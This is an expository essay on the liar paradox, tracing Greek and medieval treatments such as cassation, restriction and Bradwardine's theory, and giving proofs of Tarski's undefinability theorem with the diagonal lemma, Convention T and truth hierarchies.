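# The liar paradox and Tarski's undefinability of truth theorem

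## The liar paradox from the Greeks to the medieval logicians

The liar paradox is the contradiction that follows from a sentence which states that it is itself not true. The usual example is "This sentence is not true", and logicians call any such sentence a Liar sentence. Greek philosophers were arguing about the puzzle by the fourth century BCE, and medieval European logicians wrote about it at great length from the late twelfth century. In the 1930s the Polish logician Alfred Tarski used the same reasoning to prove that no formal language that obeys classical logic and can describe its own sentences can define truth for those sentences.

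Philosophers have drawn large conclusions from the liar paradox. Patrick Grim, for example, argued in 1991 that it rules out an omniscient being, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Liar Paradox* (2011). A more modest question is whether an ordinary agent could have a complete and correct account of which of its own sentences are true. The answer depends on which assumptions are needed to produce the contradiction.

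### The derivation and its premises

Call the sentence L. The argument runs as follows.

1. L is the sentence "L is not true".
2. Either L is true or L is not true.
3. Suppose L is true. Then things are as L says, so L is not true. On this supposition L is both true and not true.
4. Suppose instead that L is not true. That is just what L says, so L is true. Again L is both true and not true.
5. One of the two suppositions must hold, and both give the same result, so L is both true and not true.

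Line 1 supplies the self-reference. Self-reference is easy in ordinary language and can happen by accident, as when someone writes "The only sentence on the blackboard in room 101 is not true" on a blackboard without noticing that they are in room 101.

Lines 3 and 4 depend on a principle about truth. "Snow is white" is true if and only if snow is white, and the pattern seems to hold for any sentence. A statement of the form "'p' is true if and only if p" is called a T-biconditional, and Tarski's Convention T later required a definition of truth to yield every such statement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the two halves of a T-biconditional release and capture. Line 3 uses release, the step from "'p' is true" to p, and line 4 uses capture, the step from p to "'p' is true". The better medieval solutions mostly keep release and give up capture.

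The rest is classical logic. Line 2 is the law of excluded middle, and line 5 is reasoning by cases. Classical logicians also accept bivalence, the principle that every sentence is either true or false. Bivalence matters for the older wording, "This sentence is false", because one can try to avoid the contradiction by calling that sentence neither true nor false. This fails with the wording "not true", because a sentence that is neither true nor false is not true. Dropping excluded middle does not avoid the contradiction either. Suppose L is true. Then by release it is not true, which contradicts the supposition, so L is not true. Capture then makes L true, which gives the contradiction without line 2.

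A single contradiction matters because in classical logic every statement follows from it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Liar Paradox* gives a short proof. From L it follows that either L holds or 1 + 1 = 3. But the contradiction also includes not-L, so 1 + 1 = 3.

### What the ancient evidence supports

Many people call the paradox "the Epimenides", after a Cretan thinker of the sixth century BCE who supposedly said that Cretans are always liars. His remark is weaker than L. Here "always liars" means that whatever a Cretan says is false. If the remark is true, then it is false, because a Cretan made it; so it cannot be true. If it is false, it follows only that some Cretan at some time said something true, and that Cretan need not have been Epimenides. This reasoning has no step corresponding to line 4, so the remark can be false without contradiction. It is still odd that one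 can infer, from the mere fact that Epimenides made the remark, that at least one Cretan utterance is true. Arthur Prior pointed this out in 1958, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Insolubles* repeat the point.

The textual basis is also weak. The Epistle to Titus (1:12) attributes the saying to an unnamed Cretan "prophet", whom tradition identifies as Epimenides. The next verse, "This witness is true", endorses a remark that cannot be true. A reader could have noticed the paradox there, but nobody knows who first connected the passage with it.

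Eubulides of Miletus, in the fourth century BCE, is a better candidate for discoverer, but the case for him rests on one line in *Vitae philosophorum*, by the biographer Diogenes Laertius. R. D. Hicks's 1925 translation calls Eubulides "the author of many dialectical arguments", with the Liar first in a list of seven. The encyclopedia's notes translate the same words as "He raised many arguments in dialectic". In that translation, Diogenes reports only that Eubulides discussed the paradox, which does not support the claim that he discovered it.

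Chrysippus, who headed the Stoic school in the later third century BCE, wrote seven works on the Liar, fifteen books in all, according to Diogenes Laertius. Their titles suggest that the debate was already well developed. One is a reply to people who thought that a proposition can be true and false at once, another addresses those who held that the argument has false premises, and a third addresses those who tried to solve it by dividing it up. None of his treatises survives, and only some 475 fragments remain, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chrysippus*. Some modern scholars think he took the liar's words to express no proposition at all, but others reject that reconstruction.

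### Aristotle's oath-breaker and Neckham's argument

Medieval logicians called the liar and similar paradoxes insolubles (*insolubilia*), by which they generally meant hard to solve rather than impossible. They do not seem to have learned of the problem from the writers just mentioned. Cicero gives a fairly clear version in Latin, but no known treatise on insolubles cites him, and his word for such puzzles, *inexplicabilia*, does not appear in that literature. Titus played no part either. Stephen Read and Paul Vincent Spade's *Insolubles*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, reports that no medieval author is known to have noticed the logical problem in the verse. Commentators on Scripture wondered only why St Paul was quoting pagans.

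Logicians instead used chapter 25 of Aristotle's *Sophistical Refutations*, which deals with the fallacy of confusing what holds in a certain respect (*secundum quid*) with what holds without qualification (*simpliciter*). Aristotle's example is a man who swears that he will become an oath-breaker, and then becomes one. He is an oath-breaker without qualification, although he has kept that particular oath. Aristotle adds that a similar argument applies to a man who lies and speaks the truth at the same time. Many medieval readers took this for the liar paradox and classed insolubles under the same fallacy.

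The fit is poor because, on the usual reading, the man takes two oaths and keeps one by breaking the other, whereas the liar makes a single statement. But the dates support a connection. The earliest known medieval statement of the liar, by the Paris logician Adam of Balsham, comes from 1132, about when the Latin *Sophistical Refutations* began to circulate. Adam lists it only as an example of a yes-or-no question and gives no sign of seeing a paradox in it.

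Alexander Neckham, who had studied at the school Adam founded, certainly saw a paradox. In *On the Natures of Things*, which he wrote between 1200 and 1204, Socrates says that he lies and says nothing else ("lies" here means only that he says something false). Neckham argues that Socrates has asserted something, and therefore something true or something false. If it is true, then Socrates lies, so he says something false. If it is false, then he does not say something false; but what he says is either true or false, so he says something true. Either way, Socrates says something true and something false.

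Apart from its wording, this is the derivation of L. Because Neckham works with "false", he needs bivalence, which he uses to set up the two cases and again inside the second. He also states the premise that Socrates has asserted something, which the modern version leaves tacit. He offers no solution and presents the puzzle as one of the "vanities" of logic.

### Cassation and restriction

One of the earliest solutions was to deny that tacit premise. Defenders of cassation, an old word for annulling, held that a person who utters an insoluble says nothing. This view appears in the earliest known treatise on insolubles, an anonymous work from around 1200, and the theologian Stephen Langton held it at about the same date. According to the treatise, saying something requires both asserting it in the mind and uttering words. The liar does both but still says nothing, for reasons modern scholars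 find obscure. Langton's comparison with the sentence "Socrates, of whom nobody is speaking, is a man" is easier to follow. If nobody is speaking of Socrates, then nobody has asserted anything about him. If somebody is, then the description fits no one, and again nobody has asserted anything about him.

Cassation stops the derivation of L at line 1, because the words make no statement that could be called true or not true in the later lines. *Walter Segrave's 'Insolubles'*, by Read, recounts the English logician Walter Burley's reply that one has only to listen to Socrates to hear him say something. This reply misses the point, since the cassationists accepted that Socrates uttered words but denied that he said anything with them. A more serious difficulty is that if the liar's words say nothing, then they are not true, which is what they seemed to claim. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy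 sharpens this difficulty with the sentence "This sentence is either false or meaningless". A cassationist can dismiss that sentence too, but must then explain why the same words make sense when the cassationist uses them to judge it.

Support for cassation died out after about 1225. John Dumbleton revived it in the 1340s with a proper argument. He reasoned that to understand "This is false", a hearer must first find out what "this" stands for. It stands for "This is false", which contains another "this", and so on endlessly. The hearer therefore never fully grasps what the words convey, and Dumbleton held that words that communicate nothing are not a proposition.

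Restriction was far more popular. Its defenders held that a term cannot refer to the sentence containing it. They too rejected line 1, but they accepted that the speaker makes a statement and denied only that it is about itself. In Burley's treatment, if a man's first words are "I am not speaking the truth", then "truth" cannot refer to what he is now saying, and he has said nothing else for it to refer to. Medieval logicians generally counted negative statements with empty terms as true, so the man's statement is true and no contradiction follows.

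A general ban on self-reference also rules out harmless sentences. "This sentence has five words" refers to itself and is plainly true. Burley used a case of this kind against the unqualified theory. If Socrates begins to speak by saying "Something is said by Socrates", his sentence is true, and it can only be true of itself. Burley therefore limited the ban to self-reference that comes with a negative term such as "false" or "not true".

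Other cases seem to require a wider ban. Suppose Socrates says only that Plato is speaking falsely, and Plato says only that Socrates is speaking truly. Neither refers to his own statement, yet a contradiction follows, so some restricters banned loops of reference altogether. If the ban is both narrowed and widened to fit such cases, it may become the rule that terms can refer to anything unless a paradox would result, which is safe but explains nothing. Thomas Bradwardine called the restricters' principle "a concoction of those who do not know how to respond otherwise" and complained that they gave no reason for blaming self-reference rather than some other assumption.

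### Bradwardine's theory

Bradwardine wrote his own *Insolubles* at Oxford between 1321 and 1324. He allowed sentences to refer to themselves and kept bivalence, and looked for the fault in the account of truth instead. In Read's translation, a true proposition is "an utterance signifying only as things are", and a false one is "an utterance signifying other than things are". The word "only" matters because Bradwardine thought that an utterance usually signifies several things. "Some man is running" signifies that a man is running, that there is a man, and that there is a runner. The utterance is true only if all of this holds, and otherwise it is false.

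His second postulate concerns how much an utterance signifies. On the reading that his proof requires, an utterance signifies everything that follows from what it signifies, so its signification is closed under consequence.

Let A be an utterance which signifies that A is not true, and suppose that it signifies nothing else. If A is not true, then by the definition of truth, something that A signifies fails to hold. The only thing that can fail is that A is not true, so A is true. Thus from A's not being true it follows that A is true. Since A signifies that it is not true, by closure it also signifies that it is true, which contradicts the assumption that it signifies nothing else.

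So A must signify that A is not true and something else as well. Let Q be everything else A signifies, and suppose again that A is not true. Then something A signifies does not hold, so "A is not true" and Q do not both hold. Hence either A is true or Q does not hold. This disjunction follows from A's not being true, which A signifies, so by closure A signifies the disjunction too. A also signifies Q, and Q and the disjunction together imply that A is true. By closure again, A signifies that A is true.

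A signifies both that it is true and that it is not true. These cannot both hold, so A signifies something that is not the case, and by the second definition A is false. The same argument applies to an utterance that signifies its own falsehood. What is false is not true, so by closure the utterance also signifies that it is not true.

Bradwardine therefore rejects line 4, the capture step. He agrees that L is not true and that L signifies that it is not true. But L also signifies that it is true, which is not the case, so it does not follow that L is true. He keeps self-reference, release and bivalence.

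Bradwardine also anticipated an objection. When Socrates says only "Socrates utters a falsehood", Bradwardine concludes that Socrates utters a falsehood. The two use the same words, yet Bradwardine holds that his own utterance is true and Socrates' is false. He replied that Socrates' utterance refers to itself and so, by the proof above, signifies its own truth as well as its own falsehood. Bradwardine's utterance refers to Socrates' utterance and does not signify its own falsehood, so the proof does not apply to it, and it is true. This answer works if truth belongs to individual utterances, as medieval logicians believed, but it is unavailable to anyone who assigns a single truth value to a string of words regardless of who produces it.

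Modern discussion has centred on the closure postulate. As Bradwardine worded it, an utterance signifies everything that follows from *the utterance*. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Insolubles*, Spade objects that the second half of the proof needs more than this, because it infers that A is true from what A signifies, namely its untruth together with Q. Applying the postulate as worded requires a further premise, that whatever an utterance signifies follows from the utterance. Spade calls this the "Converse Bradwardine Principle". If P is any utterance that states that p, and p holds, then by this principle everything P signifies holds, so P is true by the definition of truth. Spade goes on to conclude that every utterance, paradoxical or not, signifies its own truth. The problem arises before that conclusion, since the step from p to "P is true" is capture,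 which the principle restores for every utterance, including L. Spade concedes that Bradwardine never states the principle, and that Bradwardine's solution fails if it is added.

Read first replied that Bradwardine did not need the converse principle. He argued that if Bradwardine had believed that every utterance signifies its own truth, Bradwardine would hardly have given a long proof of this for insolubles alone. Spade reasonably answered that this shows only what Bradwardine thought he was committed to. Read's 2009 reply is stronger. He interprets the postulate by how Bradwardine uses it, as closure over what an utterance signifies, and on that reading the proof works without the converse principle. This saves the theory but departs from the postulate's wording. It also does not explain why anyone should accept closure, and Bradwardine said little in its defence.

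### Segrave, Swyneshed and Heytesbury

Bradwardine's attack largely ended support for restriction, but Walter Segrave defended it at Oxford in the late 1320s or early 1330s and gave the justification that Bradwardine had said it lacked. Segrave argued that the verb "is" signifies that the whole statement is true, so the terms it joins cannot refer to anything that would make the statement signify its own falsehood. Like other restricters, he rejected line 1.

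Roger Swyneshed, writing between about 1330 and 1335, did not appeal to hidden meanings. He held that L signifies exactly what it appears to, and that things are as it signifies. But he also required that a true proposition not falsify itself, and L does, so it is false. This again blocks capture at line 4. As a result, L and its denial are both false, and a valid inference can lead from a truth to a falsehood. An example is the inference from "The conclusion of this inference is false" to a second copy of that sentence. The conclusion is false because it falsifies itself. The premise is true because it describes the conclusion correctly and does not falsify itself. Many of his contemporaries thought such results ridiculous. He also gave up bivalence for one special case, an utterance signifying that it does not signify as things are. Read and Spade know of no other medieval author who did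 so for an insoluble.

In 1335, William Heytesbury argued that if Socrates says only "Socrates is uttering a falsehood", his words cannot signify precisely what they normally do, because that would lead to a contradiction. Heytesbury declined to say what else they signify, leaving that to whoever posed the puzzle, and would not grant the step at line 4 until he was told. Later logicians stipulated that the words also signify their own truth, which brought them close to Bradwardine's view, though none of them seems to have offered an argument for it. Heytesbury was less confident than most in his solution. He rated it nearer the truth than its rivals, but wrote that he did not see how any solution could be altogether satisfactory.

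## Tarski's theorem and its proof

Bradwardine and Swyneshed avoided the contradiction by giving up capture for the Liar sentence. Tarski kept both release and capture for every sentence of the language under study, and asked which languages could contain a definition of truth that meets his requirement, Convention T.

### Convention T

Tarski's requirement involves two languages. The object language is the one whose sentences the definition sorts into true and not true, and the metalanguage is the one in which somebody writes the definition. Convention T, as Corcoran and Weber quote it in *Tarski's Convention T*, counts a formally correct definition of "true" as adequate if it has two consequences:

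- (α) every T-biconditional for the object language, with a sign-by-sign description of the sentence on the left and its translation into the metalanguage on the right;
- (β) the statement that only sentences are true.

Tarski added that (β) "is not essential", because anyone whose definition satisfies (α) can restrict it to sentences afterwards. Corcoran and Weber object that this shows how to repair a definition that does not satisfy (β), not that the requirement is unnecessary. The dispute does not affect the theorem, which concerns only (α).

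The test is easy to pass for a small language. In *Truth and Proof* (1969), Tarski imagines a language with 1,000 sentences and no word for truth. One can define truth for it with a list: x is true if and only if x is the first sentence and snow is white, or x is the second sentence and grass is blue, and so on to the thousandth. All 1,000 T-biconditionals follow. The definition contains every sentence of the language as a proper part, so it cannot be one of them. If the language had infinitely many sentences, the list would never end, and a finite formula would have to define truth instead.

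A definition could also fail condition (α) despite picking out exactly the true sentences, if the axioms of the metalanguage were too weak to prove the T-biconditionals. Tarski's theorem has two versions because of this difference between a correct definition and a provably correct one.

### Numbers for sentences

The simplest setting for the theorem is the language of arithmetic. Its variables range over the natural numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. It has signs for addition, multiplication, equality and "less than", as well as for "not", "and", "or", "if", "for every" and "there is".

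Some formulas have a free variable, which is a variable not bound by "for every" or "there is". For example, x is free in "there is a y such that x = y + y". This formula is neither true nor false by itself, but it is true of 0, 2 and 4 and not of 3. A formula *defines* a set of numbers when it is true of exactly the numbers in that set, so this one defines the set of even numbers.

None of this vocabulary concerns sentences, but the Austrian-born logician Kurt Gödel connected it to them by assigning each formula a number, now called its Gödel number. One method gives each sign a code and uses the codes as exponents of successive primes. If "0" has code 1 and "=" has code 2, then "0 = 0" gets the number 2¹ × 3² × 5¹, which is 90. Since a number has only one factorisation into primes, anyone can recover the formula from its number.

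Sets of sentences now correspond to sets of numbers, and operations on sentences correspond to operations on numbers. Gödel's work also showed that if a mechanical procedure computes such an operation, some arithmetical formula expresses it. The notation ⌜A⌝ stands for the numeral for the Gödel number of A. A formula T(x) defines arithmetical truth if, for every sentence A of arithmetic, T(⌜A⌝) is true if and only if A is true. In other words, all the T-biconditionals for T(x) are true.

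### The proof by Cantor's method

Georg Cantor proved in 1891 that no list contains every set of natural numbers. His method also shows that T(x) does not exist.

1. List all the formulas with one free variable in order of their Gödel numbers: A₀(x), A₁(x), A₂(x) and so on.
2. For each n, put the numeral for n in place of x in the nth formula. The result is a sentence, Aₙ(n). Let d(n) be its Gödel number. A machine could compute d, so an arithmetical formula expresses "y = d(x)".
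3. Suppose that T(x) defines truth.
4. Let D be the set of every n such that the nth formula is not true of n. On the supposition, "not T(d(x))" defines D. (This abbreviates "there is a y such that y = d(x) and not T(y)".)
5. That formula has one free variable, so it is somewhere on the list. Call it Aₖ(x).
6. Does k belong to D? By the definition of D, it does if and only if Aₖ is not true of k. But Aₖ defines D, so k belongs to D if and only if Aₖ is true of k. This is a contradiction, and the supposition at line 3 is false.

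The proof of Cantor's theorem uses the same central argument. In the version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Reference and Paradox* (2008), a function f assigns to each member of a set S some subset of S, and C is the set of those x that do not belong to f(x). If f(c) were C, then c would belong to f(c) if and only if it did not. In Tarski's proof, f(n) is the set that the nth formula defines, and D corresponds to C.

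Cantor concludes only that D is missing from the list, which is not paradoxical, because there are more sets of numbers than formulas and some sets must therefore lack a definition. A definition of truth would supply a definition of D and so put D on the list, which is a contradiction. Truth is therefore one of the sets that have no definition.

### The diagonal lemma and the formal Liar sentence

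The sentence Aₖ(k) states that d(k) is not the Gödel number of a true sentence, and d(k) is the Gödel number of Aₖ(k) itself. If T(x) defined truth, Aₖ(k) would be a Liar sentence.

The informal Liar refers to itself with the word "this" or with a description, as in the blackboard example. Tarski excludes words like "this" from formalised languages because their reference changes with the occasion, and the language of arithmetic cannot describe a blackboard. The substitution function d provides the self-reference instead. The same construction works for any property that a formula can express. Logicians call this general result the diagonal lemma, which states that for any formula B(x) there is a sentence G such that the theory proves "G if and only if B(⌜G⌝)".

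"The theory" can be any set of axioms that includes Robinson arithmetic, a very weak theory named after Tarski's colleague Raphael Robinson.

1. The formula B(d(x)) has one free variable, so it is Aₘ(x) for some number m.
2. Let G be the sentence Aₘ(m), which is B(d(m)).
3. By the definition of d, d(m) is the Gödel number of Aₘ(m), which is G. This is a calculation with particular numbers, and even Robinson arithmetic can prove the answer.
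4. The theory therefore proves that G holds if and only if B(⌜G⌝) does.

G contains the smaller number m and a procedure for calculating G's Gödel number from m, but not that Gödel number itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy therefore says that G is not strictly self-referential, though mathematically it behaves as if it were.

Now take any formula T(x) that someone proposes as a definition of truth, and apply the lemma to "not T(x)". The lemma gives a sentence λ for which the theory proves:

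λ if and only if not T(⌜λ⌝).

The T-biconditional for λ is:

T(⌜λ⌝) if and only if λ.

Together they imply that T(⌜λ⌝) holds if and only if it does not.

### Two versions of the theorem

The proof by Cantor's method establishes a *semantic* version of the theorem, that no formula of arithmetic defines the set of Gödel numbers of true arithmetical sentences. This version concerns the natural numbers themselves and does not involve axioms or proofs.

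Tarski's own Theorem I is *syntactic*, meaning that it concerns what a theory can derive. He stated it for a much richer system than arithmetic, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alfred Tarski* (2006) calls the language of the general theory of classes. This language has variables for individuals, for classes of individuals, for classes of those classes, and so on without end. Tarski added a theory of the language's own syntax and proved two things about the resulting system:

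- (a) However one defines "Tr" in it, one can derive the negation of some T-biconditional.
- (b) If the system is consistent, nobody can construct in it a definition that satisfies Convention T.

Part (b) follows immediately, since a consistent theory never proves both a sentence and its negation. Eastaugh (2015) points out in *Tarski* that the theorem must assume consistency because an inconsistent theory proves every sentence, including all the T-biconditionals.

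For arithmetic, part (a) follows in one step from the diagonal lemma, which gives a sentence λ that the theory proves equivalent to "not T(⌜λ⌝)". Since λ cannot also be equivalent to T(⌜λ⌝), the theory proves the negation of the T-biconditional for λ. The argument produces such a λ for any formula T(x), without first assuming that T(x) defines truth.

The semantic version follows from the syntactic one. Everything Robinson arithmetic proves is true, so the T-biconditional it refutes is false, and T(x) does not define truth. The converse inference fails because the falsity of some T-biconditional does not by itself rule out a consistent theory with false axioms that proves every T-biconditional, whereas Theorem I does.

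Eastaugh states the theorem, as is common, for theories whose theorems a machine could list. The proof does not use this restriction, so it applies even to the theory whose axioms are all the truths of arithmetic, which no machine could list.

### Is λ a defective sentence?

Someone sympathetic to the medieval cassationists might object that the proof relies on a sentence that says nothing, and that nobody should expect a definition of truth to cover such a sentence.

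λ is built from T(x), the substitution function and some numerals, so if T(x) is a formula of arithmetic, λ is a sentence of arithmetic, as meaningful as any other. Suppose we define truth as "x is even". Then λ is equivalent to the ordinary arithmetical statement that its own Gödel number is odd. The definition is wrong about λ whether the number is odd or even. If it is odd, λ is true but the definition does not count it as true. If it is even, λ is false but the definition counts it as true.

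So λ would be a Liar sentence only if T(x) defined truth, which is the assumption the proof refutes. Arithmetic therefore contains no Liar sentence. A critic who insists that λ is defective must attribute the defect to T(x), since the rest of λ is plain arithmetic. The critic then concedes that T(x) is not an arithmetical formula, which is Tarski's conclusion about any truth predicate for arithmetic.

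### What the proof assumes

The argument carries over to any language and theory that meet these conditions:

- The language has names for its own sentences, and one of its formulas expresses the substitution function. For the syntactic version, the theory must also be able to calculate that function's values.
- Negation is classical: of a sentence and its negation, exactly one is true.
- The T-biconditionals cover every sentence of the language to which T(x) belongs, including sentences that contain T(x).
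- For part (b) of Theorem I, the theory is consistent.

The proof has a condition that is easy to overlook, which is that an arithmetical formula must express the substitution function for the numbering. Some numberings give even numbers to the true sentences of arithmetic and odd numbers to everything else. No machine could compute such a numbering, but relative to it, "x is even" does define truth. This does not contradict the theorem, because no arithmetical formula expresses the substitution function for that numbering. With an ordinary numbering, substitution is mechanical and the proof works.

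Adding "T" to arithmetic as a new, undefined symbol, with all the T-biconditionals as axioms, also leads to a contradiction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy states the theorem in a form that covers this case: any theory that extends arithmetic and contains every T-biconditional is inconsistent. The third condition is essential here. If the axioms cover only sentences without "T", there is no T-biconditional for λ and the contradiction does not arise.

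### Truth up to a fixed complexity

Arithmetic can define truth for large parts of its own language. The complexity of a sentence here is the number of times it switches between "for every" and "there is" once all of these quantifiers are at the front. "For every x there is a y such that x < y" switches once.

The truth of a sentence without quantifiers, such as "2 + 2 = 5", can be calculated, so some arithmetical formula T₀(x) defines truth for all such sentences. The next class contains sentences of the form "there is an x such that A(x)", where A(x) has no quantifiers. Such a sentence is true if and only if T₀ holds of the Gödel number of A(n) for some number n. This condition is expressible in arithmetic, and it defines truth for the new class. The construction can continue, and each further block of quantifiers in the sentences adds a block to the truth formula. Murawski (2014), in *Na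 marginesie artykułu prof. Adama Nowaczyka „Zrozumieć Tarskiego”*, reports that for any fixed number of alternating quantifiers, a formula with the same number and kind of quantifiers defines truth.

These partial truth predicates avoid the Liar paradox because each one's λ lies outside its range. Suppose T₅ defines truth for sentences with five alternating blocks of quantifiers, beginning with "there is". Its λ is equivalent to a sentence that begins with "not T₅". Moving the negation inwards swaps "there is" and "for every" throughout, so the resulting sentence begins with "for every" and falls outside T₅'s range. Theorem I still applies, and the T-biconditional for λ fails, but T₅ only has to satisfy the T-biconditionals for sentences within its range.

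Every sentence of arithmetic has finitely many quantifiers, so some partial truth predicate covers it. Tarski's theorem rules out a single arithmetical formula that defines truth for every such sentence.

### Provability and incompleteness

Provability, unlike truth, is definable without any such bound. A formal proof is a finite sequence of sentences, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a rule. If a machine can recognise the axioms and the rules, it can check a proof. Arithmetic can therefore express "there is a number that codes a proof of the sentence with number x".

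Tarski uses this contrast to derive a form of Gödel's incompleteness theorem for axiomatised theories of arithmetic that are sound, meaning that everything they prove is true.

1. An arithmetical formula defines the set of provable sentences.
2. No arithmetical formula defines the set of true sentences.
3. So the two sets differ.
4. Every provable sentence is true, so the difference must consist of true sentences that the theory does not prove.

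Adding true axioms that a machine can recognise does not help, because the argument applies to the enlarged theory as well. The argument does not apply to some less expressive theories, such as elementary geometry and the elementary algebra of the real numbers, where the provable sentences are exactly the true ones.

Applying the diagonal lemma to "x is not provable" identifies an unprovable truth, which this derivation does not. The lemma gives a sentence G that is equivalent to the statement that G is not provable. If the theory proved G, G would be false and the theory would be unsound. So the theory does not prove G, and G is true. No paradox follows, because the step from G to "G is provable", the counterpart of capture, is invalid.

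### Dates and priority

Tarski obtained most of the results in his monograph on truth in 1929, according to a note in Tarski (1935), *Der Wahrheitsbegriff in den formalisierten Sprachen*. His former teacher Jan Łukasiewicz presented the work to the Warsaw Scientific Society on 21 March 1931, but the Polish text did not appear until 1933. The undefinability theorem was a late addition. Tarski had found a way to define truth for languages with a highest order of variable, but the method had failed for the general theory of classes, and he did not yet know whether the failure was accidental.

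In another of the monograph's notes, which Murawski quotes, Tarski writes that he owes the method of proof to Gödel, who had used it for somewhat different purposes in his 1931 paper on incompleteness. Tarski added Theorem I and the sketch of its proof after the manuscript had gone to the printer. The earlier version contained only conjectures pointing in the same direction, based partly on his own investigations and partly on a short announcement Gödel had published a few months before. Murawski takes Tarski to be claiming that he reached the result independently. The note supports a weaker claim, that Tarski suspected the result before he saw Gödel's full paper and then proved it by Gödel's method.

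Gödel discovered the undefinability of truth before Tarski did. According to an account quoted in Silver's mailing-list post *Proof "from the book"*, he was working on the consistency problem and looking for an arithmetical definition of truth. He found that truth has no such definition but provability does, which led him to incompleteness. He published the incompleteness theorem without the result about truth. Murawski attributes this to caution, since David Hilbert and his ideas dominated the foundations of mathematics and Gödel expected a hostile reception for talk of truth. This fits Gödel's recollection, quoted in Cieśliński's *How Tarski Defined the Undefinable* (2015), that people had viewed the idea of mathematical truth as distinct from provability "with greatest suspicion".

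The safer reference for the discovery is Gödel's letter of 12 October 1931 to the set theorist Ernst Zermelo, which gives the argument. Some accounts instead cite a 1931 letter to the mathematician John von Neumann.

The German translation of Tarski's monograph is dated both 1935 and 1936 in the literature, because it belongs to a journal volume dated 1935 that seems to have come out only in 1936. Preprints were probably available late in 1935. Tarski added a postscript to this edition in which he allowed stronger metalanguages than he had in 1933. With these he could define truth for the general theory of classes after all. He noted that the theorem still held wherever the metalanguage was of no higher order than the object language.

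## Object languages, metalanguages and the alternatives

Tarski's theorem rules out defining truth for a language within that same language, but leaves open defining it in a richer one. Tarski spent much of his 1933 monograph explaining how to construct such a definition.

### Satisfaction

Tarski's definition of truth begins with satisfaction, a relation between formulas and the objects they are true of. For example, the number 2 satisfies "x is at most 3", but the number 5 does not. Tarski started with this relation because defining truth for the shortest sentences and then working up to longer ones works for "not" and "or", but not for "every". The sentence "every x is at most 3" contains no shorter sentence, since removing "every x" leaves "x is at most 3", which is not a sentence because x is free.

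A formula can have any number of free variables, so Tarski used infinite sequences of objects. The first member of a sequence is the value of the first variable, the second member is the value of the second variable, and so on. His main example was a language about classes, with inclusion as its only predicate. The same method works for a language whose variables range over the numbers 1, 2 and 3 and whose only predicate is "is at most". A sequence s satisfies:

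- "xₖ is at most xₗ" if and only if the kth member of s is at most the lth;
- "not A" if and only if s does not satisfy A;
- "A or B" if and only if s satisfies A or s satisfies B;
- "every xₖ is such that A" if and only if A is satisfied by s and by every sequence that differs from s only in the kth place.

A sentence is true if and only if every sequence satisfies it.

The four clauses are enough to handle the sentence "some x is at most every y", where x is the first variable and y the second. There is no clause for "some", but "some x is such that A" means "not every x is such that not A".

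1. A sequence satisfies "x is at most y" if its first member is at most its second.
2. A sequence that begins with 1 satisfies "every y is such that x is at most y", because 1 is at most 1, 2 and 3. A sequence that begins with 2 or 3 does not, because the formula fails when the second member is 1.
3. So the sequences that satisfy "not every y is such that x is at most y" are those that begin with 2 or 3.
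4. No sequence satisfies "every x is such that not every y is such that x is at most y", because changing the first member to 1 always produces a failure.
5. Every sequence therefore satisfies the negation of the sentence in line 4. That negation is "some x is at most every y", so the sentence is true.

From line 4 onwards, no variable is free, so the numbers in the sequence no longer matter. For the same reason, any sentence is satisfied either by every sequence or by none.

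The clauses explain satisfaction for long formulas in terms of satisfaction for shorter ones, so they use the word they are supposed to define. Tarski removed the circularity by saying that a sequence s satisfies a formula F if and only if s and F stand in every relation that obeys the four clauses. This definition quantifies over relations between sequences and formulas, which the object language generally cannot do. *Tarskian Truth Theories over Set Theory* (Enayat, 2026) also stresses that the clauses need a suitable set-theoretic framework to give a non-circular definition. Standard set theory can define satisfaction for any structure whose domain is a set, such as the natural numbers, but by Tarski's theorem it cannot do so for the universe of all sets.

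### The Liar sentence in the metalanguage

Let "Tr" be the predicate defined this way, and let c be the sentence "c is not Tr". Since "Tr" is a word of the metalanguage, c is a sentence of the metalanguage. Only object-language sentences are Tr, so c is not Tr. That is what c states, so c is true in the ordinary sense.

The argument stops there because a contradiction would require the T-biconditional for c, "c is Tr if and only if c is not Tr", and Tarski's definition yields T-biconditionals only for sentences of the object language. Self-reference is still allowed, since c refers to itself. Saul Kripke stresses in *Outline of a Theory of Truth* (1975) that Tarski's approach contains no prohibitions, only theorems about what a classical language can and cannot do.

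### Languages of infinite order

Tarski compared languages by the order of their variables. Variables for individuals have order 1, variables for classes of individuals have order 2, and so on. If a language has a highest order, its satisfaction relation has a higher one, and a metalanguage with variables of higher order can define it.

The general theory of classes has variables of every finite order, so evaluating its formulas requires sequences containing objects of all these orders. The satisfaction relation for this language therefore belongs to no finite order. In 1933 Tarski required metalanguages to conform to the theory of finite types, in which no variable can range over such relations, so his method failed for this language.

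The stronger metalanguages of the 1935 postscript remove this obstacle. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they use either set theory or a theory of transfinite types, in which a class can have members from all the lower types at once.

Tarski (1944), in *The Semantic Conception of Truth and the Foundations of Semantics*, states the general requirement that the logical part of the metalanguage must be "essentially richer" than that of the object language. He considered this condition both necessary and sufficient for defining truth. If it fails, one can usually translate the metalanguage into the object language and reconstruct the liar there. One can still add "true" as an undefined term and state axioms for it. Tarski preferred a definition because it is as safe as the mathematics used to state it, whereas new axioms might bring the paradox back.

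### The hierarchy

A metalanguage has sentences of its own, and a definition of truth for them requires another metalanguage. Repeating this step gives a hierarchy.

- L₀ has no truth predicate. It contains "Snow is white".
- L₁ adds "true₁", which applies to the true sentences of L₀. It contains "'Snow is white' is true₁".
- L₂ adds "true₂", which applies to the true sentences of L₁, including the one just given.

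Every sentence is covered by a truth predicate at the next level up, but no single predicate covers all levels. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Semantic Theory of Truth* points out that a language that defined truth for the whole hierarchy would have to define truth for its own sentences, and so would be inconsistent.

Logicians still study such hierarchies. In *Tightness and solidity in fragments of Peano Arithmetic*, Gruza, Kołodziejczyk and Łełyk (2026) use theories that add n truth predicates to the standard axioms of arithmetic. Each predicate applies only to sentences built from arithmetic and the earlier predicates, and its axioms resemble Tarski's clauses, such as the clause that the negation of a sentence is true if and only if the sentence is not true. These theories prove that any two of their truth predicates agree on every sentence that both cover.

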